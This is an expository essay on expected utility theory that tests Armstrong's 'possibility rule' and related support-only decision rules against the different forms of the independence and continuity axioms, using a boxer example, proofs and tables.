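# Which decision axioms rule out decision rules that ask only whether an outcome is possible

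## Lotteries, the four axioms, and a rule that asks only whether something is possible

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will lead to. The orthodox answer, expected utility theory, is to give every possible result of an option a number for how good it is (its utility), multiply each number by the probability of that result, add up the products, and take the option with the highest total. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave this rule a foundation by proving that an agent whose preferences meet four fairly plain conditions, the axioms, chooses as though it were following the rule, whether or not it does the calculation.

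Some decision rules depend only on which results are possible, so a one-in-a-million chance of a result counts as much as a 99 percent chance. Most people who meet such a rule feel that something is wrong with it. It is much less obvious which of the four axioms the rule breaks, and the answer depends on exactly how the axioms are stated.

### Outcomes, lotteries and mixtures

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a book-length defence of the axioms, defines an outcome as a description of how things turn out that captures everything the agent cares about. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Suppose a boxer has three possible futures: (A) she becomes heavyweight champion, (B) she has a comfortable career outside the ring, or (C) she ends up with a crippling injury. One lottery might give her a 20% chance of A and an 80% chance of B. A certain outcome is also a lottery,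 in which that outcome has probability 1. Capital letters stand for outcomes and small letters for lotteries.

The support of a lottery is the set of outcomes with non-zero probability. The lottery just described has support {A, B}, and its support would still be {A, B} if her chance of the title fell from 20% to one in a billion.

Lotteries can have other lotteries as prizes. The mixture pa + (1 − p)c gives lottery a with probability p and lottery c otherwise. Suppose a is the boxer's lottery above, c gives B and C a 50% chance each, and p is 1/4. Her chance of the title is then 1/4 × 20% = 5%, her chance of the comfortable career is 1/4 × 80% + 3/4 × 50% = 57.5%, and her chance of injury is the remaining 37.5%. Expected utility theory treats this two-stage lottery as the same as a one-stage lottery with those three probabilities, an assumption called the reduction of compound lotteries.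 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* passes over it as a technical assumption, but someone who enjoys the suspense of a second draw would reject it, unless the outcomes already include the suspense.

When p lies strictly between 0 and 1, the support of a mixture of two lotteries is the union of their supports, so mixing can add possible outcomes but never remove any.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare represent lotteries as vectors of probabilities, which form a simplex with one dimension fewer than there are outcomes. For the boxer's three outcomes, the simplex is a triangle. Its corners are the certain outcomes, the other points on each edge are lotteries that exclude one outcome, and the interior points are lotteries in which all three can happen. A rule that depends only on supports can distinguish the corners, edges and interior from each other, but it can't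 distinguish two lotteries in the interior, or two on the same edge between the corners.

Suppose the boxer cares about having had a shot at the title. If outcomes include everything she cares about, "comfortable career after a real shot" and "comfortable career, never had a shot" are two different outcomes. She can then give the first a utility of 1 and the second a utility of 0 and maximise expected utility, so no axiom would exclude her. Gustafsson makes the general point that if there is no limit on how finely outcomes can be divided, requirements such as the ban on cyclic preferences are compatible with any sequence of choices. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. We can test the boxer's rule only if the outcomes record what happens to her and the chances stay in the lotteries.

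The basic preference relation between lotteries is "at least as good as", judged by the agent's own standards. Lottery a is better than lottery b if a is at least as good as b but b is not at least as good as a. They are equally good if each is at least as good as the other.

### The four axioms

Preferences are complete if, for any two lotteries, the agent considers one at least as good as the other. Between a 30% chance of $100 and a 10% chance of $400, it may prefer either or find them equally good, but it must have a view. This requirement is contentious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching sixty, and reports that many philosophers think rationality does not demand an opinion on every pair.

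Preferences are transitive if, whenever a is at least as good as b and b at least as good as c, a is at least as good as c. Gustafsson illustrates the cost of violating this with an academic in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. A dean who knows this can swap the contracts round the cycle for $20 a time. Three swaps later the academic holds the original offer again and is $60 poorer. (Somebody who sees the whole series of offers coming can escape this particular version, as Gustafsson concedes before he builds harder ones.)

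Independence is roughly the condition that adding the same chance of the same third outcome to two lotteries does not change how an agent ranks them. Suppose an agent prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because it doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing. Now suppose each option has a one-in-three chance of being replaced by nothing. The first becomes a two-in-three chance of $1 million and the second a one-in-three chance of $3 million. Many people now switch to the $3 million gamble, since they risk getting nothing either way, and this switch violates independence. The economist Maurice Allais drew attention to such preferences in the early 1950s, and decision theorists still disagree about whether having them is a mistake.

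Continuity is the axiom that if b lies between a better lottery a and a worse lottery c, then there is some probability at which a mixture of a and c is exactly as good as b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam.

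People resist this axiom when the worst outcome is terrible, because they doubt that anyone would accept any probability of death for $10. The encyclopedia replies that people cross the street to pick up a dropped $10 bill, even though traffic kills pedestrians. Even so, not everyone finds the axiom reasonable. In *On the Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem, Part 1*, MacIver (2013) starts a long list of objections to the theorem by claiming that preferences over lotteries are discontinuous.

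Independence and continuity each have several versions. The differences rarely matter when all four axioms are assumed together, because the standard sets all lead to the same theorem, but the versions are not interchangeable when considered individually. Gustafsson points out that the standard axiomatisation uses a logically weaker form of independence than the most straightforward one, and that a still weaker form does not yield expected utility even with the other three axioms. Anyone who claims that a rule "satisfies independence" therefore has to say which version they mean.

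### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and the agent has preferences over all lotteries on them. By the theorem, the preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some function u assigns each outcome a real number such that lottery a is at least as good as lottery b exactly when a's expected utility is at least b's. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of p × u(O) over its outcomes O, where p is the probability of O.

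The proof uses the best and worst outcomes as fixed points, which in the holiday example are Cardiff and Amsterdam. By continuity, every outcome in between is exactly as good as some lottery between these two. The chance of the best outcome in that lottery becomes the intermediate outcome's utility, which is 3/4 for Bangkok. By independence, the agent can replace each outcome inside a lottery with its equivalent gamble and end up with something equally good. Reduction of compound lotteries then turns the result into a single chance of the best outcome. A lottery with half Bangkok and half Amsterdam becomes a 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 chance of Cardiff. Independence also ensures that a higher chance of the best outcome is better than a lower one, so the agent can compare any two lotteries by comparing these chances.

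The utilities are unique once one has chosen a zero and a unit. Moving Amsterdam from 0 to 1 and Cardiff from 1 to 5 moves Bangkok from 0.75 to 4 without changing anything about the agent. The numbers therefore don't measure how intensely one person enjoys Cardiff compared with another. They represent which risks this agent will trade for which. The dispute is only about whether to accept the axioms, because the mathematics of the theorem is beyond serious doubt. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out the existence and uniqueness proofs in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

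The "only if" half is the useful one for testing strange decision rules. An agent who maximises expected utility satisfies all four axioms, and an agent whose choices fit no utility function violates at least one of them.

### A chance at the title

On 30 July 2014 the mathematician Stuart Armstrong published a short online post about what could go wrong without the continuity axiom. The usual worry is that some goods might then matter infinitely more than others. His example was an agent that maximises euros and uses the amount of sex it gets only to break ties. This is a case of lexicographic utility, a list of utilities in order of priority. Armstrong saw nothing wrong with it, because in practice the euros would always decide, and the agent would still be maximising expected utility, though of a non-standard kind.

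Armstrong was bothered by an agent who resolves to act so that, at some point, it will have had a chance of becoming heavyweight champion of the world. He claimed that this criterion is compatible with every axiom except continuity. He therefore thought the main purpose of continuity was to rule out the reasoning of "I could have been a contender" (the washed-up boxer's lament in the 1954 film *On the Waterfront*), in which only having had the chance matters, and that ruling out infinitely important goods was secondary.

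A reader asked him to spell it out, with a set of outcomes, a set of lotteries and an actual preference relation, and added that it sounded more like a violation of independence. Armstrong obliged. He imagined a reasoner who can bind itself in advance and so, in effect, makes a single decision for all time. This gets rid of the awkward "at some point there will have been", because there is now only one lottery to assess, the one that the agent's whole plan produces. Then he defined a score:

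f(a) = 1 if outcome A has non-zero probability in a, and f(a) = 0 otherwise.

The agent picks the lottery with the higher score. This is the possibility rule, the simplest of the support-only rules, which rank lotteries by their supports alone. It is complete and transitive because it ranks lotteries by numerical scores. Armstrong was less sure about independence, because he had come across two forms of the axiom and his rule satisfied only one of them.

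The rule leads the boxer to bad choices. Suppose lottery a gives her a one-in-a-million chance of the title and otherwise the crippling injury, while b gives her the comfortable career for certain. Then f(a) = 1 and f(b) = 0, so the rule requires her to choose a. It also gives her no reason to exchange a for a 99% chance of the title, because that scores 1 as well.

Armstrong remarked that the criterion is empty in the real world, because almost anything has some chance of happening, even his becoming heavyweight champion. Every available option therefore scores 1, and the agent is indifferent between them. The rule distinguishes between options only when some probabilities are exactly zero. This is common in toy models, where the modeller decides what is impossible. An agent with this rule could reverse its choice because one modeller entered 0 where another would have entered 0.000000001.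 Armstrong allowed that a quantum version sounds less stupid. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of the universe, so the boxer would be making sure that he is champion in at least one branch.

### Two relatives, and the test

The possibility rule ranks a guaranteed title and a one-in-a-million chance of the title equally. The three-class rule fixes this flaw without using probabilities. It ranks lotteries in which A is certain first, those in which A is possible but not certain second, and those in which A is impossible last. It is still a support-only rule, because A is certain exactly when the support is {A}.

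The other related rule ranks each lottery by the best outcome in its support, instead of focusing on a single fixed outcome. An agent who follows this best-possible-outcome rule is an extreme optimist. The rule reduces to Armstrong's if A is better than every other outcome and the others are all equally good.

The table below shows the three rules applied to some of the boxer's lotteries, where A is better than B and B is better than C. The last column gives expected utility for comparison, with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C.

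| Lottery | Possibility rule | Three-class rule | Best possible outcome | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 1 | 2 | A | 1 |
| 99% A, 1% C | 1 | 1 | A | 0.99 |
| One in a million A, otherwise C | 1 | 1 | A | 0.000001 |
| B for certain | 0 | 0 | B | 0.5 |
| 50% B, 50% C | 0 | 0 | B | 0.25 |
| C for certain | 0 | 0 | C | 0 |

No choice of utilities would make the last column agree with any of the other three, for a reason that applies to all support-only rules. Suppose such a rule maximised expected utility. If two outcomes had different utilities, a 90–10 mixture of them and a 10–90 mixture would have different expected utilities. But the two mixtures have the same support, so the rule must rank them equally. All outcomes must therefore have the same utility, which makes the agent indifferent between all lotteries. So a support-only rule that ranks some lottery above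 another does not maximise expected utility, and by the theorem it violates at least one axiom. The three rules in the table are all complete and transitive, so each must violate independence, continuity or both.

It matters which axiom rules out the boxer's rule, because the two are not equally well supported. Gustafsson thinks there are compelling arguments that anyone who violates completeness, transitivity or independence will in some situation pay for what they could have kept for free. For continuity, he finds only something close to such an argument. If Armstrong was right that only continuity rules out the boxer's rule, the case against her rests on the least well defended of the four axioms. The case against her is stronger if his reader was right.

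We can test whether a proposed rule satisfies each axiom by stating the axiom precisely and looking for lotteries a, b and c, and a weight p if the axiom calls for one, on which the rule and the axiom conflict. If no such conflict exists, we have to prove that.

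## Testing a rule against each form of independence

Armstrong's rule satisfies two of the four forms of independence that decision theorists use and violates the other two. In each form, a, b and c can be any lotteries, and p can be any probability strictly between 0 and 1. The symbols ≽, ≻ and ~ mean "at least as good as", "better than" and "exactly as good as".

- Weak independence: if a ≽ b, then pa + (1 − p)c ≽ pb + (1 − p)c.
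- Strict independence: if a ≻ b, then pa + (1 − p)c ≻ pb + (1 − p)c.
- Indifference independence: if a ~ b, then pa + (1 − p)c ~ pb + (1 − p)c.
- Full independence: a ≽ b if and only if pa + (1 − p)c ≽ pb + (1 − p)c.

Full independence implies the other three forms. Its left-to-right direction is the weak form. When a and b are equally good, applying the weak form once to a over b and once to b over a gives the indifference form. The right-to-left direction adds that if b is worse than a, b's mixture can't be as good as a's, which gives the strict form.

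An agent with complete preferences that satisfies both the strict and the indifference forms also satisfies full independence. If a is at least as good as b, then a is either better than b or equally good, so one of the two forms implies that a's mixture is at least as good as b's. Conversely, suppose a's mixture is at least as good as b's. If a were not at least as good as b, then b would be better by completeness, and b's mixture would be better than a's by strict independence, which contradicts the supposition. The two forms are therefore the two halves of full independence, and a strange rule may violate one and satisfy the other.

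### Where the forms came from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated independence, even in the 1953 third edition of their book. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, trace the omission to an unusual use of the word "utility". For von Neumann and Morgenstern, a utility corresponded to a whole class of equally good lotteries, and they mixed these classes probabilistically instead of mixing individual lotteries. Mixing classes only makes sense if it doesn't matter which member of a class goes into the mixture, so they were implicitly assuming indifference independence.

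Mixing utilities has been compared to adding masses. Physicists have established by experiment that replacing one of two joined objects with another of the same mass leaves the total mass unchanged. The corresponding claim about lotteries is about people's preferences, and many people's choices contradict it.

Norman Dalkey spotted the hidden assumption in 1949, but few people noticed his paper, and the economist Edmond Malinvaud made the point in print in 1952. By then others had started to state the axiom explicitly. Marschak (1950), in *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility*, made it the fourth of four postulates from which he derived the maximisation of expected utility. John Nash used the same condition in the same issue of *Econometrica*, and both men stated it in the indifference form. Herman Rubin had already stated the full form in a 1949 working paper.

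Many economists later credited the axiom to Paul Samuelson, who had learned of it from Marschak. In 1950 Samuelson exchanged letters with the statistician Leonard Savage, who had claimed with Milton Friedman that weaker conditions on mixtures were enough for expected utility. Samuelson convinced Savage that the theory needed the full independence axiom, and Savage convinced Samuelson that a reasonable person should accept it.

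Mathematicians then looked for the weakest sufficient assumptions. In 1953, Israel Herstein and John Milnor showed that the indifference form is sufficient even if one assumes it only for equal mixtures, with p = 1/2. Herstein and Milnor's axioms, which Qin and Shubik (2015) restate in *A note on uncertainty and perception concerning measurable utility*, include a fairly demanding kind of continuity. In 1967, Jensen instead assumed the strict form and a milder continuity axiom. Fishburn and Wakker call his version of the theorem the most popular one today. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, identifies Rubin's biconditional as the straightforward version of independence and Jensen's strict form as the weaker one behind the standard axiomatisation.

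Ozbek (2023), in *Expected utility, independence, and continuity*, describes this as a trade-off: a theorist who assumes a stronger continuity axiom can use a weaker independence axiom. An agent who maximises expected utility satisfies all four forms of independence, but we have to test any other rule against each form separately.

### Reversals, new ties and lost ties

Gustafsson lists seven ways to violate full independence. Four of them involve lotteries that the agent can't compare, so an agent with complete preferences can violate it in only three ways. Mixing a and b with the same c can reverse a strict preference, turn it into a tie, or turn a tie into a strict preference.

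| Effect of mixing a and b with c | Weak | Strict | Indifference | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The preference reverses | violated | violated | – | violated |
| A tie appears | – | violated | – | violated |
| A tie disappears | violated | – | violated | violated |

Reversals are common among people. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein 2023) reports the choices of 7,932 students who answered two questions. The first offered $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000. The second offered a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000. Mixing each option in the first question with a 75% chance of nothing gives the options in the second. About 44% of the students took the $3,000 in the first question and the chance of $4,000 in the second, and another 5% reversed in the opposite direction. Osborne and Rubinstein say that they belong to the 44% and see nothing wrong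 with it.

One might hope that a ban on reversals would be enough for expected utility, since a reversal looks like the only real inconsistency of the three. Gustafsson shows with an invented theory that it isn't. His "Cancelling Utility Theory" divides outcomes into good, neutral and cancelling ones. A lottery's score is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if that would be negative. A good outcome scores 1 and a neutral one 0, but if we mix each half and half with a cancelling outcome, both mixtures score 0, so a tie has appeared. Ties can also disappear. A neutral and a cancelling outcome both score 0, but half-and-half mixtures with a good outcome score 1/2 and 0. The theory never reverses a preference, and it satisfies completeness, transitivity and Jensen's continuity axiom, yet it is not a version of expected utility. (Gustafsson doesn't find it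 plausible either. Its only job is to be a counterexample.)

So a test for independence has to check ties. Most of the problems for support-only rules involve ties, because these rules treat so many different lotteries as equally good.

### The possibility rule

Since a mixture's support is the union of its ingredients' supports, Armstrong's score f (1 if A is possible, 0 if not) obeys a simple formula for every p strictly between 0 and 1:

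f(pa + (1 − p)c) = max(f(a), f(c)).

The value of p has dropped out.

Suppose f(a) ≥ f(b). Then max(f(a), f(c)) ≥ max(f(b), f(c)), because lowering one of two numbers can't raise their maximum. The rule therefore never produces a reversal, so it satisfies weak independence. If f(a) = f(b), the two maxima are equal, so the rule never breaks a tie and satisfies indifference independence as well.

Suppose f(a) = 1 and f(b) = 0, and let c be A. Both mixtures score 1, so the strict preference for a over b becomes a tie. This violates strict independence. It also violates full independence, because b's mixture is at least as good as a's although b is not at least as good as a. Any other c in which A is possible gives the same result.

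Under this rule, the boxer must choose a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of the title, and a crippling injury otherwise, over a certain comfortable career. Suppose she then learns that, whichever she chooses, there is one chance in a thousand that the boxing authorities will award her the title, and that otherwise she will get what she chose. The title is now possible either way, so the rule makes her indifferent between the two. Her preference has changed because of an event that her choice doesn't affect and that gives her the same outcome under both options.

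Ozbek splits independence into parts, which shows more exactly where the possibility rule fails. Scale independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the worst outcome not change their ranking. Translation independence requires that, when two mixtures share an ingredient, replacing it with a different one in the same proportion not change their ranking. Together the two parts are equivalent to full independence. The possibility rule satisfies scale independence, since a greater chance of injury never creates or removes a chance at the title, so testing the rule only by adding bad outcomes would miss its failure. The rule violates translation independence, because the boxer's two mixtures tie when the shared ingredient is A but not when it is C.

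This also explains how Armstrong, who blamed continuity, and his reader, who suspected independence, could both be right about different lists of axioms. The rule satisfies indifference independence at every weight, so it satisfies Herstein and Milnor's version, which covers only equal mixtures. Since the rule does not maximise expected utility, their theorem implies that it must fail their continuity axiom. On Jensen's list, however, it fails independence.

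The possibility rule produces only new ties, not reversals. Gustafsson's argument that a new tie is irrational needs notably stronger assumptions than his argument against reversals, so the rule's violation is somewhat easier to defend than a reversal would be.

### The three-class rule

The three-class rule scores a lottery 2 if A is certain, 1 if A is possible but not certain, and 0 if A is impossible. A mixture of two lotteries scores 2 if both score 2, and 0 if both score 0. In every other case A is possible but not certain, so the mixture scores 1.

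The score of a mixture thus depends only on the scores of the lotteries in it, so if two lotteries have the same score, their mixtures do too, whatever c is. This means the rule satisfies indifference independence. The table covers lotteries with different scores. Each cell gives the score of the better lottery's mixture, then the score of the worse lottery's mixture.

| Common ingredient c | a scores 2, b scores 1 | a scores 2, b scores 0 | a scores 1, b scores 0 |
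|---|---|---|---|
| A is certain | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A is possible but not certain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A is impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The first number is never smaller than the second, so there are no reversals and the rule satisfies weak independence. But five of the nine cells contain a tie, and each tie violates strict independence. Despite its extra class, the three-class rule satisfies the same two forms of independence as the possibility rule and fails the same two.

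In the middle column, if the boxer compares a guaranteed title with a guaranteed comfortable career, the c that exposed the possibility rule has no effect. Mixing both options with A gives 2 against 1, and mixing both with B gives 1 against 0, so she keeps her preference in both cases. It disappears only when c is itself uncertain, such as an even chance of A and B.

### Why no support-only rule satisfies strict independence

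A common ingredient of that kind works against every support-only rule. Take any such rule, and suppose that it ranks some lottery a above some lottery b. Let c = ½a + ½b, and mix a and b half and half with c:

½a + ½c = ¾a + ¼b

½b + ½c = ¼a + ¾b

Strict independence implies that the first mixture is better than the second. But the support of each mixture is the union of the supports of a and b, so a support-only rule must rank them equally. This contradiction shows that no support-only rule that satisfies strict independence ever ranks one lottery above another. If such a rule has complete preferences, it is indifferent between all lotteries.

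The proof uses neither continuity nor transitivity. It needs completeness only for the last step, from "no lottery is better than any other" to "all lotteries are equally good". Its one background assumption is the reduction of compound lotteries, which lets us write ½a + ½c as ¾a + ¼b. Someone who accepts strict independence can therefore reject the boxer's rule, and every other rule of its kind, without taking a view on continuity.

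Osborne and Rubinstein prove a lemma that extends the result beyond supports. If an agent satisfies independence and prefers one prize to another, it also prefers a higher chance of the better prize to a lower one. The proof has two steps, and both need only the strict form of independence. Suppose A is better than B. Mixing each with B, at a weight of one quarter on the added B, shows that a 75% chance of A (otherwise B) is better than B for certain. Mixing each of these two lotteries with the 75% lottery, at a weight of one third on the added lottery, leaves the 75% lottery unchanged and turns B into a 25% chance of A. So a 75% chance of A is better than a 25% chance.

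The same steps work for any two probabilities, and when a and b are lotteries instead of prizes. An agent who satisfies strict independence and prefers a to b must therefore recognise infinitely many grades of goodness between them. So any rule that sorts lotteries into a finite number of classes violates strict independence, unless it puts them all into one class.

An obvious repair to the boxer's rule is a threshold. She might decide that a one-in-a-million chance is too small to count and require at least a 1% chance of the title. Her new rule still has only two classes, so it also fails strict independence. It violates weak and indifference independence as well, which the original possibility rule satisfied. For example, a 1% chance of the title (otherwise B) and a guaranteed title both meet the threshold, so they tie. If we mix each half and half with B, the chances fall to 0.5% and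 50%, and only the second still meets the threshold, so the tie is broken. The possibility rule avoids this problem because diluting a lottery with B never reduces a positive chance of the title to zero.

### What strict independence lets through

Strict independence excludes every support-only rule, but it doesn't exclude every rule in which a tiny chance makes an enormous difference. Suppose the boxer now prefers whichever lottery gives her the higher probability of winning the title. If two lotteries give her the same nonzero chance, she breaks the tie by looking at the other outcomes. If neither gives her any chance, she finds them equally good.

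To make this precise, let v(B) = 1 and v(A) = v(C) = 0. Write P(a) for the probability of A in lottery a, and V(a) for the expected value of v. Then a is better than b in two cases:

- P(a) > P(b); or
- P(a) = P(b) > 0 and V(a) > V(b).

Otherwise b is at least as good as a. The rule is complete and transitive because it amounts to giving each lottery a pair of numbers and comparing the first numbers, then the second numbers if the first are equal. The first number is P, and the second is V if P is positive and 0 if it is not.

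It also satisfies strict independence. Mixing a and b with c in the same proportion multiplies the differences between their values of P and between their values of V by p. If a was better because of its higher P, its mixture still has the higher P. If a was better because of the tie-break, P(a) and P(b) were equal and positive. The mixtures' values of P are also equal and positive, so the tie-break still applies and still favors a's mixture.

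But B and C tie, since neither gives her any chance at the title. If each is mixed half and half with A, she compares ½A + ½B with ½A + ½C. Both give her a 50% chance of the title, so the tie-break applies and she prefers ½A + ½B. The rule therefore violates indifference independence, along with the weak and full forms.

These values are hardly more attractive than Armstrong's original. If the boxer has any chance of becoming champion, she prefers a comfortable career to a crippling injury, and if she has none, she doesn't care which she gets. The rule is no longer support-only, because it depends on how large the probabilities are. But it keeps some of the contender's reasoning, since raising her chance of becoming champion from zero to one in a billion still changes what she cares about.

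The boxer's possibility-dependent tie-break shows that strict independence is not enough by itself once continuity is gone, a question the comments on Armstrong's post left open. A commenter had tried to show this by taking an ordinary expected utility maximiser and declaring two of its unequal outcomes equally good. That breaks transitivity, because a fifty-fifty mixture of the two is still better than one and worse than the other, whereas the boxer's tie-break keeps transitivity. Conversely, the possibility rule satisfies the indifference form of independence but violates the strict form. Neither form implies the other, so anyone who gives up continuity and wants the whole of independence has to assume both, or state the full form.

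Ozbek credits the economist David Kreps with a proof that strict independence and Jensen's continuity axiom together imply the indifference form. The boxer with the tie-break must therefore violate that continuity axiom. She prefers ½A + ½B to ½A + ½C, and prefers ½A + ½C to B. But mixing any amount of B, however small, into ½A + ½B brings her chance of the title below 50%, which makes the mixture worse than ½A + ½C.

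### A checking procedure

These examples suggest a way of checking any proposed rule, assuming that its preferences are complete.

1. Write the rule as a function of the lottery, and work out the score of pa + (1 − p)c from the scores of a and c. If it is the weighted average, p times the score of a plus (1 − p) times the score of c, the rule satisfies full independence and the test is over. Mixing then multiplies the difference between two scores by p, which can't change its sign or make it zero. Osborne and Rubinstein use this argument for an agent who ranks lotteries by the total probability of a good prize.
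2. Look at lotteries over just two outcomes. Osborne and Rubinstein set as an exercise the proof that only three rankings of such lotteries satisfy their biconditional axiom. A higher chance of the first outcome is always better, or it is always worse, or all the lotteries are equally good. If the rule does anything else, it violates full independence.
3. Take two lotteries that the rule ranks one above the other. Mix both with the best outcome, then with the worst, then with an even mixture of the two lotteries themselves. If a tie appears, the rule violates strict independence. If the ranking reverses, it violates the weak form too.
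4. Take two lotteries that tie but are otherwise as different as possible, and mix both with the best outcome, with the worst, and with one of the pair. If the tie disappears, the rule violates indifference independence, and therefore weak independence.
5. If no c causes trouble, prove that none can. For the possibility rule, the formula with the maximum did this for the weak and indifference forms.

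Step 2 is quick, but a rule can pass it and still violate independence. The boxer's tie-break rule, for example, looks orthodox on any two outcomes, and the violation appears only when all three are considered.

Another of Osborne and Rubinstein's examples violates independence in every possible way. Their agent wants as few possible outcomes as it can get, perhaps because it has to prepare for each one. This rule is support-only because it depends only on the number of outcomes in the support. Certain A and certain B tie, with one possible outcome each, but if we mix both half and half with B, the first has two possible outcomes and the second still has one, so they no longer tie. Certain B is better than an even chance of A and B, but if we mix both with A, each has two possible outcomes and they tie. Certain A is better than an even chance of B and C, but if we mix both with that same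 even chance, the first has three possible outcomes and the second has two, so the preference reverses.

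## Testing a rule against each form of continuity

Armstrong blamed continuity for the would-be contender's reasoning, but continuity has three common forms, and his possibility rule satisfies two of them. In the formulas, a, b and c again stand for any lotteries.

- Solvability: if a ≻ b ≻ c, then pa + (1 − p)c ~ b for some p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Archimedean axiom: if a ≻ b ≻ c, then pa + (1 − p)c ≻ b and b ≻ qa + (1 − q)c for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1.
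- Mixture continuity: the weights p from 0 to 1 at which pa + (1 − p)c ≽ b form a closed set, and so do the weights at which b ≽ pa + (1 − p)c.

A set of weights is closed if it contains every weight that its members approach. The set of weights from 0.2 to 1 is closed if it includes 0.2 but not if it leaves 0.2 out, because its members 0.21, 0.201, 0.2001 and so on approach 0.2.

Suppose a ≻ b ≻ c, and the boxer faces a mixture that gives her a with probability p and c otherwise. As p rises from 0 to 1, the mixture goes from worse than b to better than b. Solvability requires the mixture to tie with b at some value of p. The Archimedean axiom requires the mixture to be worse than b for some p above 0 and better than b for some p below 1. Mixture continuity implies both requirements. It also applies when b ties with a or c, which matters a great deal for the possibility rule.

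Solvability and the Archimedean axiom depend only on the agent's ranking, so Ozbek calls them order-theoretic. He calls mixture continuity topological, because it also depends on which probabilities are close to each other. It implies the other two. If a ≻ b ≻ c and preferences are complete, every weight from 0 to 1 belongs to at least one of the two closed sets in the axiom. The first set contains 1 and the second contains 0. Two non-empty closed sets can't cover an interval without sharing a point, so the mixture ties with b at some weight, as solvability requires. The second set is closed and doesn't contain 1, so it can't contain weights arbitrarily close to 1. The mixture is therefore better than b at some weight below 1, which is half of the Archimedean axiom. The same argument at 0 gives the other half.

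### Support-only rules

The possibility rule gives every lottery a score of 1 or 0. With only two scores, no lottery can be better than one and worse than another, so a ≻ b ≻ c never holds. Solvability and the Archimedean axiom require something only when a ≻ b ≻ c, so the rule satisfies both trivially.

Mixture continuity requires the set of weights α at which αA + (1 − α)B is at least as good as A to be closed. Under this rule, the mixture is as good as A for every α above 0, even one in a billion, but not when α is 0. The set therefore includes weights as close to 0 as we like but not 0 itself, so it isn't closed and the rule violates mixture continuity.

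Under the three-class rule, a ≻ b ≻ c holds only when A is certain in a, possible but not certain in b, and impossible in c. Any mixture of a and c with a weight on a strictly between 0 and 1 makes A possible but not certain, so it ties with b. The rule therefore satisfies solvability, which requires only one such tie. It violates the Archimedean axiom because no such mixture is better or worse than b. It also violates mixture continuity because the mixture is at least as good as b at every weight on a above 0, but not at 0.

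The three-class rule shows that solvability doesn't imply the Archimedean axiom. The Archimedean axiom doesn't imply solvability either, though the example is contrived. Suppose the boxer puts the certain comfortable career alone in the middle, every other lottery with a rational chance of the title at the top, and every lottery with an irrational chance at the bottom. The mixtures of any top lottery with any bottom one include both rational and irrational chances, so some are better than the comfortable career and others are worse. None ties with it, because a certain outcome is never a mixture of other lotteries.

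With three outcomes ranked A ≻ B ≻ C, the best-possible-outcome rule violates all three forms. Any mixture of A and C with a positive chance of A ties with A, so it is better than B. No weight on A makes the mixture tie with B, and no weight above 0 makes it worse than B. The weights at which the mixture is at least as good as B are again all those above 0, so the set is not closed.

All three rules violate mixture continuity, and so does every other complete and transitive support-only rule that ranks some lottery a above some lottery c. All mixtures of a and c with weights strictly between 0 and 1 have the same support, so these rules rank them equally.

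- If m is better than c, the mixture is at least as good as m at every weight just above 0, but not at 0.
- If m is not better than c, it must be worse than a. The mixture is then at most as good as m at every weight just below 1, but not at 1.

In both cases one of the sets in the axiom isn't closed, so mixture continuity excludes these rules even if we don't assume independence. The proof in the previous section excluded them using strict independence, without assuming continuity.

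The boxer's rule, with its threshold of a 1% chance, also fails mixture continuity. It sorts options into only two classes, so it trivially satisfies solvability and the Archimedean axiom. But mixture continuity requires the set of weights p at which B is at least as good as pA + (1 − p)B to be closed, and under her rule that set includes every weight below 1% but not 1% itself.

All these rules leave gaps, because they rank nothing between an impossible title and a possible one. Preferences are order-dense if, whenever one lottery is better than another, a third lies strictly between them. Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık (2022), in *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology*, trace a form of continuity that combines order-density with solvability to the statistician Herman Wold in the 1940s and 1950s. This form follows from mixture continuity,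 and it prevents a rule from satisfying solvability just by having too few classes.

### Rules that use the size of the chances

Now suppose the boxer wants the highest chance of the title and, when two lotteries give her the same chance of it, prefers the one with the higher chance of a comfortable career. Her utilities are lexicographic. Her preferences satisfy every form of independence, because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks the differences between them in both chances by the same proportion.

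But she violates every form of continuity. She prefers any chance of the title, even if the alternative is the injury, to a certain comfortable career. So no mixture of A and C with a positive chance of A is tied with B or worse than B, and the set of weights on A at which the mixture is at least as good as B includes every weight except 0.

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the failure of solvability with points in the plane, and a similar example works for lotteries. Let a = ½A + ½B, b = ⅓A + ⅔C and c = B. In the mixture pa + (1 − p)c, the chance of the title is p/2, so the mixture is worse than b while p is below 2/3. At p = 2/3 it becomes ⅓A + ⅔B, which is better than b because it gives her the same chance of the title with no risk of injury. No value of p therefore makes the mixture exactly as good as b. These three lotteries satisfy the Archimedean axiom, and the rule's violation of that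 axiom appears when the lotteries compared are A, B and C themselves.

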